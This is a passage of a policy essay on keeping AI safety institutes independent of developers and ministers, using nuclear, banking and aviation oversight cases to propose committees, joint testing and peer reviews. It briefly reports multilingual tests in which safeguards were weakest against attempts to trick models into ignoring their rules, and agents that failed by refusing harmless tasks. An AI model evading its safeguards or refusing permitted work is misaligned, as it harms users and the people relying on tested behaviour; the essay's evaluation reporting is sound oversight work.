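American nuclear regulation has had such a committee for much longer. In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the US Atomic Energy Commission in a letter that there was too little evidence to be sure a new type of reactor, planned near Detroit, would be safe there. The commission approved construction two months later and tried to keep the letter from the public.

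Congress found out, and in 1957 it wrote the committee into law. The commission had to send the committee every application to build or run a power reactor, and had to publish the committee's reports, except for classified parts. The commission's successor, the NRC, still appoints the members, up to 15 of them, for four-year terms. NRC staff normally answer the committee's letters in writing, and those replies are also public, so anyone can compare what the committee advised with what the agency did.

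In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and work to the minimum that the law requires. Because of the committee's legal status, he could not abolish it by order.

The committee's legal status didn't ensure that anyone acted on its warnings. In 1977 one of its members, Jesse Ebersole, asked the NRC about a kind of small leak that could make operators believe a reactor had plenty of water when it was running dry. He got the idea from Carl Michelson, an engineer at a public power company. An NRC memo of January 1978 described the danger to the agency's own reviewers, but nobody sent it to the people running the plants. Fourteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made that mistake and turned down the emergency cooling.

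Ebersole asked the question during the review of a different plant, in Oregon, and the full committee had not made it a formal recommendation. A public letter demanding an answer might have had more effect.

### Investigations after the damage

Inspectors general can read internal emails and question staff under oath, so they often discover failures that an advisory committee would miss, but usually too late to prevent them.

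At the end of December 2002, nine months after workers found the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general reported on the plant's delayed shutdown. Investigators had the draft order to close the plant and could trace how the agency had abandoned it. Without their inquiry, the public might have learned only that inspectors had missed the corrosion.

An inspector general can expose how an agency made a decision but can't make the agency agree that it was wrong. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the inspector general's criticism and defended his staff's judgement. GAO then reviewed the case and in 2004 recommended clearer guidance on when to shut a plant, but the NRC disputed that recommendation.

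IndyMac, a bank, received $18 million from its parent company in May 2008, and a senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. That kept the bank just inside the top capital category. It failed on 11 July. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, revealed the backdating that December, and his office later found that other thrifts had done the same.

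Thorson's staff found it because American law requires an inspector general to review any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. No minister or agency head had to ask for the inquiry, and none could quietly decide against it. The equivalent for AI would be an automatic review whenever a model causes serious harm of a kind the institute had tested for and reported as unlikely.

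The two inquiries show that investigators with full access to internal papers can tell a bad judgement from a broken rule, which outsiders have not been able to do for any AI institute. Neither inquiry shows that oversight prevents capture. Officials may behave better if they expect an inspector to read their emails, but any bad decisions they avoid as a result leave no record.

### How overseers lose their force

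Industry ties can weaken a directing board more than an advisory one, because a directing board often chooses who runs the body. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board while he was also a director of Goldman Sachs and owned its shares. The Federal Reserve began supervising Goldman in September 2008. The New York Fed requested a waiver to let him stay, and while the request was pending he bought about 37,000 more Goldman shares. He was also leading the search for the New York Fed's next president. He resigned in May 2009. Directors don't take part in bank supervision, and nobody showed that he had helped Goldman, but in 2010 Congress barred the directors who represent banks from voting to appoint Reserve Bank presidents.

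A body can also withhold information from its overseers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a small group of experts that advises the US Energy Secretary on safety at nuclear weapons plants. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to information and facilities. The board objected, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened its access rights in law. Congress could do this by amending the board's existing statute, but UK AISI's advisory board has no such statute.

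Ministers can close an advisory body that has no legal basis. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had an advisory board that kept minutes and whose members were chosen through the public appointments process. In 2023 the government closed the board and replaced it with a pool of experts whom officials could consult when they wanted. One member told The Record that the news came "on short notice". Officials who choose the expert for each question can avoid anyone they expect to disagree with them.

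Inspectors general have more legal protection, but it did not stop President Trump from dismissing about 17 of them in January 2025, with short emails that cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on agency heads has since strengthened the president's legal position, although it concerned limits on the grounds for dismissal, not notice.

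A vacancy can have a similar effect with less publicity. Jill Baisinger signed the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2024) as acting inspector general, and Duane Townsend signed the 2025 edition in the same role. Acting officials may do the job well, but one who hopes the president will make the appointment permanent has a reason not to investigate why the White House wanted CAISI's reports stopped.

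### A design for an AI institute

An AI institute most needs a small statutory committee that sees its work before it is published. Nine members would be enough. Parliament's science committee, the national academies and ministers could each choose three, so that none of them controlled a majority. With single five-year terms, members would not have to worry about reappointment, and the law should list the only grounds for removing them.

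Members should hold no shares in a developer and have no contract or job offer from one. The rule should also cover their employers' contracts with developers, which the EU's rule doesn't clearly cover. A total ban would exclude almost everyone who works at the testing organisations, so the law could allow up to two members with such ties and keep them out of decisions about the developers concerned. Two recent former employees of developers would also be useful, if they were kept out of decisions about their former employers.

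All nine members should have security clearance and be able to read the unredacted report, the test plan, the draft that went to the developer, and every comment from the developer or a minister. Reading them in a secure room could reduce the risk of leaks. If only three members could read the evidence, the committee would repeat the EU panel's problem.

Within 30 days of each publication, the committee would issue a public letter stating whether the conclusions had changed after outside comments and whether the evidence justified the changes. It would send a private warning at once if it thought the institute had missed a serious danger. It shouldn't approve each report, because waiting for nine part-time members could add to delays.

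Ministers would be legally required to answer each of the AI committee's recommendations, though they could still reject them. Similar rules already exist elsewhere. The US Energy Secretary has 45 days to publicly accept or reject recommendations from the nuclear weapons safety board, and the British government must respond to its climate advisory committee's annual progress report by a fixed date each autumn.

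The committee would cost little. If its members worked 30 days a year at £800 a day, their fees would come to £216,000. Five full-time staff at £100,000 each would bring the total to £716,000, about 1% of UK AISI's £66 million.

The national auditor would also carry out an automatic review after a serious failure, and each year would check a few randomly chosen reports against the institute's internal files. The law should name the parliamentary committee that questions the institute, so that another government reorganisation couldn't leave the institute without one. The director would appear before the committee twice a year and would have a legal right to tell MPs that a minister had stopped a report.

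In the United States, GAO could appoint and house the committee, so that the president could not dismiss its members. The committee would need a statute to guarantee its access to CAISI's classified results.

Finding nine suitable people would probably be the hardest part. Bengio already advises UK AISI and sits on the EU panel, which suggests that suitable people are scarce. If the same few experts advised every institute, the institutes might share blind spots, and a developer that won those experts over would have supporters on several committees.

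## Shared testing by several countries' institutes

The main argument for shared testing is that a developer gains little from one institute's silence about a fault if another institute is about to publish it. This holds only if the second institute could find and publish the fault without the first one's help, and some kinds of "joint testing" do not allow that.

| What the institutes share | What each still does alone | Effect on a developer's leverage |
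|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as test questions and the software that runs them | Gets the model, runs the tests, publishes | Little; testing becomes cheaper and results easier to compare |
| One model, which they test in parallel | Nearly everything | Falls, because the developer has to influence each institute separately |
| A joint team that writes one report | Very little | Falls if members can publish a dissent, but may rise if every member must approve the text |
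| Results, when one country relies on another's tests | At most a brief check | Rises, because softening one report now affects several countries |

Parallel testing costs the most because the institutes repeat each other's work, and a finance ministry might see that as waste. Relying on another country's results is the cheapest option and probably the most tempting one for small countries, few of which could afford an institute the size of UK AISI.

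### The network and its three exercises

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership has not changed and does not include China.

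The network mostly compares methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guide to good practice, which members completed around a July meeting in Seoul. The guide advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to perform at its best. Members also use the network to pursue national aims. For example, CAISI (2026) said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

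In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. On school maths problems, the American institute measured a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams compared code and outputs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked out the final answer and how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would have agreed on a score about six points too low.

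On a reading test, the teams' scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and this time the gap came from their methods rather than a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions it gave the model. An institute that wanted a model to look less capable than it is could put less effort into testing it, and a second team's higher score might be the only clue.

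The second exercise, which the network published in June 2025, tested models' safeguards in ten languages. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests involving five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language reviewed the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. One model gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time and the other more than 60%, but the report doesn't identify them. Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese, but most of the other results come from a single run by Singapore.

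Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the third exercise, in July 2025. It tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of private information. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). These rates understate the models' safety, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish one.

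In the same exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. In one set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others. Each model had only one attempt per task in the fraud and leak tests, so two careful institutes repeating them could easily disagree about individual tasks without either being biased.

Members did not share the work evenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published reports and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. It found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. A member that runs no models has no results of its own to publish if it disagrees with the leaders.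 However, the reports may leave out some work, and Canada may have chosen its role.

Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a smaller one that Singapore has since run with a partner.

These exercises improved testing methods, but they provide almost no evidence about developers' leverage over the institutes. Every model named in the reports had open weights, so its developer could not have withheld access to it.

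### The British and American tests of 2024

The developers' leverage mattered more when the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, because the developers controlled early access to both models. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude, which is closer to parallel testing than to a joint team's work.

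The o1 report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), shows that a second tester can rank a model differently from the first. On the American institute's 40 public hacking tasks, o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's "apprentice" level tasks, many of them private, o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. Either institute's results alone would have given readers the wrong idea of how o1 ranked.

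A report like that would be hard to produce now that CAISI can't publish its assessments.

### When institutes fail together

Suppose three institutes test the same model, and each would disclose a serious problem with probability 0.6, whatever the others do. All three stay silent with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. The chance that at least one speaks up is therefore:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that all three lose access together. The public can learn of the problem only in the other 70% of cases, so the chance falls to:

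0.7 × 0.936 ≈ 0.66

That is barely better than the 0.6 from a single institute with secure access. Adding more institutes hardly helps, because the figure cannot exceed 0.7 while they share that risk. Reducing the shared risk helps much more. Two institutes with a 0.1 chance of losing access together would disclose the problem with probability 0.9 × 0.84, or about 0.76, which is higher than the probability for three institutes with the larger shared risk.

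The numbers are invented, but institutes do share risks, including through common tools. In the third exercise, the British, European and Australian testers all used CAISI's version of a hacking benchmark, so a fault in that code could have distorted all their results. The fraud and leak tests relied partly on the same two AI models to mark the answers, and in most languages those models were more lenient than human markers. The human markers caught this, but institutes that shared the automated markers without using human ones would all be too lenient in the same way.

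Several institutes can depend on the same supplier. If they rent computers from one cloud company, they could all lose service in the same dispute. A developer that gives access to its models voluntarily is also a shared supplier, because its managers can shut out every institute with one decision.

The hardest risk to reduce is that most leading developers answer to one government. The White House's September 2026 request to delay testing concerned Britain, but a similar request about all foreign testers could have cut off the network's nine other members at once. The EU AI Office could still use its legal powers, but only once a model was on the EU market.

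UK AISI would gain most from partners that get the models they test in a different way and write their own tests. Shared software is still useful for routine work, as long as someone runs a sample of the tests on different software.

### Britain's offer and the G20

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. He named no countries and gave no terms or budget. Britain would need the developer's agreement to share access to an unreleased model, though it can lend its testers without anyone's permission.

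The offer could make testing more or less independent, depending on how other governments use it. If UK AISI trained their staff and helped them run their own tests, developers would have more testers to win over. If those governments simply accepted British reports, a developer that influenced UK AISI would influence all of them.

Burnham also wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims for it: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public. The aim of independent checks is the closest to shared testing, but it leaves open who would choose the experts and whether a developer could refuse them.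 UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

So far this is only a British proposal. Governments have agreed only on the network's name and membership, Britain's role as coordinator, and a guide to testing methods. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain would have to persuade an American government that had recently tried to delay British tests and a Chinese government that has no institute in the network. Burnham will host the summit in Manchester next November, but Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) warns that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

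### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banking has a longer record of overlapping supervision. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study of American banks that state and federal examiners rate in turn, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported worse loans under federal examiners, so the tougher examiners seem to have changed what banks admitted as well as their ratings. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed.

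Alternating federal and state bank examinations exposed the state examiners' leniency but didn't end it, because they partly reversed the federal downgrades on their next turn. The ratings were confidential, so depositors couldn't see the pattern. AI institutes that test in parallel should therefore publish their results side by side, or at least have someone compare them.

The euro area went further in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 of the largest banking groups from national authorities. A team of ECB and national staff supervises each group, usually under a leader from outside the group's home country.

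In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig compared banks that had lent to the same companies. Banks supervised by the ECB had to hold more capital against those loans than banks that stayed with a national supervisor. The researchers concluded that national supervisors had favoured larger banks and that the ECB removed this bias. Because the loans went to the same companies, differences between the banks' customers can't easily explain the result.

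Central supervision also had drawbacks. The banks' own estimates of risk became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not directly supervise. Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez argued on theoretical grounds in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (2021) that local supervisors may investigate less if a central body with different aims makes the decisions. UK AISI's testers might likewise put less effort into finding a fault if an international committee could decide to keep it secret.

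The ECB can demand a bank's records, fine the bank and withdraw its licence, whereas the AI network is voluntary and its members depend on developers for access. The European evidence therefore supports giving an international body powers like the ECB's, but offers much less support for a voluntary network.

### Shirking, leaks and vetoes

Critics of pooling worry that each institute will take less responsibility for a test it shares with others. Suppose each of the three institutes relaxes because it expects the others to catch any problem, and its chance of disclosing one falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The chance that at least one discloses it is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, still slightly better than the 0.6 for one diligent institute. The group would do worse than that institute only if each member's chance fell below about 0.26.

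Dividing the work can have a similar effect. In the third exercise, members split up the analysis of the hacking results to save effort. That was sensible for a study of methods, but in a safety test it would leave fewer people to notice a colleague's mistake. For each joint test, members could make one institute responsible for each risk and have a second repeat a sample of its work.

The fear of leaks is harder to answer, because adding testers also adds chances for theft or carelessness. If each institute has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of three leaks a shared secret is almost 6%. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as chemical weapons data and ways around a model's safeguards. Institutes could apply the same rule to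 each other by sharing scores and methods while keeping their own dangerous questions secret. They could not then repeat each other's most sensitive tests exactly, but a leak at one institute would expose only that institute's questions.

Giving each institute a veto over a joint report would do the most damage. If each of the three institutes would independently agree to disclose the problem with probability 0.6, the public would learn of it with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22, compared with 0.6 if one institute acted alone.

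Institutes can work together without requiring unanimity, just as the ECB's supervisory board normally decides by simple majority. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for AI companies to bring in several evaluators and let them report where their conclusions differ. Governments could adopt the same rule by agreeing that each institute may publish its own results on a fixed date, even if the others aren't ready.

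## Peer review of national regulators by other countries

Institutes that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, but comparing their results doesn't show why one of them dropped a test or softened a report. In a peer review, officials from other countries examine the regulator itself, reading its files and questioning its staff rather than testing products. Unlike many domestic overseers, foreign reviewers don't depend on the host country's ministers for their jobs or budgets. But most reviews need an invitation, and the host can usually ignore the findings.

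### How a nuclear review works

The best-established reviews of this kind are in nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, has run its Integrated Regulatory Review Service since 2006. A review has six steps.

1. **Invitation.** A government asks for the review and agrees its scope. Japan's 2007 review covered nuclear power plants but left out radiation protection.
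2. **Self-assessment.** The regulator compares itself with the IAEA's safety standards and sends the reviewers its documents. In Japan's case, a small team also came four months early to choose the main issues.
3. **Visit.** Senior regulators from several countries spend one or two weeks with the host. The NRC received 20 experts for two weeks in 2010, and they also went to two nuclear power stations.
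4. **Findings.** The team writes recommendations, milder suggestions and a list of good practices. The regulator comments on a draft.
5. **Publication.** The host decides whether to publish the report, and most do.
6. **Follow-up.** A smaller team returns a few years later to check progress. Five experts went back to the United States in 2014.

These reviews can lead to changes even without penalties. Reviewers who returned to Britain in January 2024 closed 19 of the 24 recommendations from 2019, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*. That is a good record, although a willing government may have been planning some of the changes anyway.

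EU law requires member states to invite an international review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years. The IAEA has no such requirement, so a government outside the EU that expects a critical review can avoid it by not requesting one. The IAEA also has a conflict of interest. Its reviewers check whether a regulator is separate from those who promote nuclear power, but the IAEA's own statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

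### What reviewers missed in Japan

Ten foreign experts spent six days in June 2007 with the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes NISA as "effectively independent" of the pro-nuclear office in the economy ministry to which it was attached. It notes that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promoting nuclear power. The reviewers only suggested that Japanese law could reflect NISA's independence "more clearly in future".

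The reviewers also listed NISA's communication with local residents as a good practice, in the same year that NISA asked Chubu Electric for friendly questions. They were unlikely to learn of that request in six days of interviews, since neither NISA nor Chubu Electric had a reason to mention it.

Other findings were more useful. The law let inspectors enter a plant and question people only during set periods, and the reviewers recommended that they be able to do so at any time. They suggested more work on accidents worse than those a plant was designed to survive. They also wanted NISA to make sure utilities learned from foreign plants.

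Japan never acted on the finding on inspections, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who later assisted another IAEA team (*IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). No follow-up visit had taken place by March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, led by the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 it concluded that the accident was the result of "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant. TEPCO and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but didn't order the company to act. Earlier, regulators had told utilities that they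 needn't plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification.

That is about as clear a description of capture as any official inquiry has produced, and it contradicts the IAEA's verdict five years earlier. The comparison is a little unfair to the IAEA's team, because the inquiry had about six months, conducted more than 1,000 interviews, had legal power to demand documents, and knew from the disaster where to look. Still, the documents on tsunami risk existed in 2007, and reviewers might have found something similar if they had picked a few safety decisions and read the full correspondence.

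The IAEA returned in January 2016 to review NISA's successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The team had 19 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff (Nuclear Engineering International). The team found that the new authority had shown independence and transparency but needed stronger technical skills (IAEA (2016)). It also wanted better inspections, and the authority's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted the criticism.

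This time Japan changed its law, in 2017, and a follow-up team in January 2020 found that the country had strengthened its inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The new inspection system was in full operation that April, nearly 13 years after the first team had asked for unrestricted access. The review wasn't the only reason for the change, because Japan now had a new regulator and the memory of Fukushima.

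The favourable assessment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's independence in 2016 also came from a short visit by invitation, much like the one in which reviewers misjudged NISA. The authority's later refusal to let the Tsuruga reactor restart is better evidence of its independence. Japan has kept up the reviews, though, with another team visiting in early 2026. The authority posted that team's report a week after the IAEA sent it (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

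### A clean report before the Irish crash

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have examined countries' financial systems and supervisors under the Financial Sector Assessment Program since 1999. In its 2006 update on Ireland, the IMF concluded that "the outlook for the financial sector is positive". Within five years, Ireland's banks had collapsed and the country had borrowed about $30 billion from the IMF.

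*The IMF's Role in Ireland* (Donovan, 2016) traced what went wrong. The IMF's staff asked for detailed supervisory data and didn't get it. The banks ran the stress tests themselves in consultation with the staff, but the staff had no chance to discuss the banks' own results with them in Dublin. The IMF team calculated that banks could cope if 5% of mortgages went bad after a 40% fall in house prices. House prices fell by about 51%, and bad loans, including those on commercial property, peaked at almost 25% of lending. The IMF's analysis left out the risks of commercial property lending, which did even more damage than mortgages.

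The reviewers also said little about the regulator. Later inquiries found that the regulator had not supervised the banks closely and had hesitated to act on problems it knew about. IMF staff told Donovan afterwards that they should have said the central bank and the regulator were understaffed.

Irish officials remembered the 2006 update as comforting, and an official Irish inquiry called such a favourable report from an international body "clearly unhelpful". An AI institute with a clean report from foreign experts could likewise find it easier to dismiss critics at home.

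The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examines the IMF's work in many countries before the 2008 crisis and attributes its shortcomings to groupthink, poor analysis and "intellectual capture". Staff were sometimes in awe of the central bankers whose work they were reviewing, and shared their belief that advanced financial systems were sound. The IMF criticised German and Canadian banks for earning less than American and British ones, although the higher American and British profits were a sign of trouble.

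Staff also censored themselves. Some thought that strong dissent could ruin their careers, or that management would side with a government against them. One person who had worked on a large country described the final meetings as "really just negotiation sessions on language". Governments occasionally asked the IMF to replace members of a team. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office did not think open political pressure was a major cause of the failure, but it thought self-censorship might have been.

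It also treated missing data as a minor cause, because the IMF had ignored much of the data it had. So Ireland's refusal to share information probably explains only part of the 2006 mistake. Better access would have helped most if the reviewers had also been willing to doubt the official forecast of a gentle fall in house prices. AI reviewers could be similarly reluctant to doubt official views if they all came from the small group of people who test models.

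After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF made stability assessments compulsory every five years for the 25 most important financial sectors. Before that, governments could decline. The United States, where the crisis began, didn't get its first full assessment until 2010.

### Reviews that cost something to fail

Some reviews carry a penalty for failing. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign aviation regulators, not individual airlines, against international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

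India lost its top rating in January 2014, partly because its regulator had too few inspectors. The government agreed to hire 75 more, and India got its rating back in April 2015.

Thailand's case took much longer. In early 2015, auditors from the United Nations' aviation body, whose audits are compulsory for member countries, found serious gaps in Thai oversight. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. By October, Thailand had split up its aviation department, which had both regulated airlines and run airports. The United States downgraded Thailand anyway in December and didn't restore its top rating until April 2025. The penalties seem to have pushed Thailand to create a new regulator within months, but the regulator took years to become competent.

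The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body set up to fight money laundering, has experts from other countries review a member's laws and how well they work, then publishes the report. A country with bad results normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the task force can put it on a public "grey list" to warn banks to take more care.

There is reasonable evidence that the list changes what countries do. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listing led banks to move money away and made countries more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The exact figure is doubtful because listed countries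 tend to have other problems that scare investors, but a government would notice a reduction even a quarter as large.

The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that countries were much weaker at putting them into practice. An AI institute could similarly adopt a good conflict-of-interest policy just before a review and then seldom apply it.

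Penalties also give governments a reason to pressure the reviewers. In February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first blocked the listing of Pakistan, according to press reports, and the task force listed it only that June. The World Bank's rankings of business rules carried no formal penalty, but governments still lobbied over them. The bank scrapped the rankings in 2021 after outside lawyers found that its leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition. As in Laffont and Tirole's theory of capture, the people who hold the information need more protection when more is at stake.

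### Examining an AI institute

No AI safety institute appears to have gone through a review like these. The network of institutes compares testing methods but doesn't examine whether its members are independent. The nearest proposal is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023), which calls for an international body to certify countries' oversight of AI, modeled partly on the aviation and money-laundering reviews. Countries would refuse imports made with AI from places that failed certification. The plan covers national rules as a whole and would need far more agreement between governments than a review of a few testing bodies.

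A narrower review would look at how the institute deals with developers and ministers.

| Subject | What reviewers would do | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Compare the full terms with what the institute has told the public | Secrecy clauses, unless new agreements allow for review |
| Changes to draft reports | Choose several reports themselves and trace each softened conclusion to the comment before it | Dangerous details, which the institute could black out |
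| Dropped tests | Ask the testers separately what they had wanted to run, and check the answers against the plans | Staff who fear for their jobs |
| Staff interests | Match shares, past employers and later jobs against who led each test | Privacy law, which coded names would partly solve |
| Pressure from ministers | Interview current and former directors with no other official in the room | A government that won't release its own letters |

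The reviewers should choose the reports themselves, because an institute would naturally offer the ones it thought were best. NISA and the Irish banks both did much to shape what their reviewers saw.

The cases also suggest setting a fixed date for each review, so that a government can't put it off after a bad year. Ten years between reviews may suit nuclear regulators, but two seems more sensible for AI, since CAISI had three heads in 2026 alone. Judging by the cases, the reviewers should also publish their report themselves within, say, 60 days, with the government's reply attached and only dangerous or classified details removed.

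Few countries have people who can judge the quality of a frontier model test. But most of the work listed in the table needs an auditor or an investigator more than an AI researcher. A team of eight could have three model testers and five people from audit offices and from aviation, nuclear or bank regulators. This mixed team would also be less likely than a team of AI specialists to share the institute's assumptions.

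If each of the network's ten members were reviewed every two years, there would be five reviews a year. With three testers spending three weeks on each, the reviews would take 45 person-weeks a year, or about one person's working year shared among ten institutes. Even small members could spare that much staff time, although some may not yet have anyone suitable to send.

Choosing a host for the reviews is harder. The network knows the subject best, but its members might go easy on each other because each would expect a review in turn. A rule against reviewing a country that has recently reviewed yours would help a little. The OECD has more experience with such reviews. It has reviewed individual regulators, such as Ireland's utilities commission, with help from their foreign counterparts. But the United States is the OECD's largest funder and home to most of the leading developers. An American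 official on a team reviewing UK AISI might want the institute to be gentler with American companies. The OECD could run the reviews if the team leader came from a country without a major developer and nobody could remove a reviewer without publicly giving reasons.

The penalty for ignoring findings should be modest, at least at first. Other institutes could agree to stop relying on the results of a member that refused a review or left a serious finding unanswered for a year. Developers would then have to repeat their tests elsewhere, which would give them a reason to want the institute fixed. But this penalty would have little effect on a government that doesn't value its own testers. It would also have little effect on CAISI if it still can't publish its assessments, because other countries would have few of its results to rely on in the first place.
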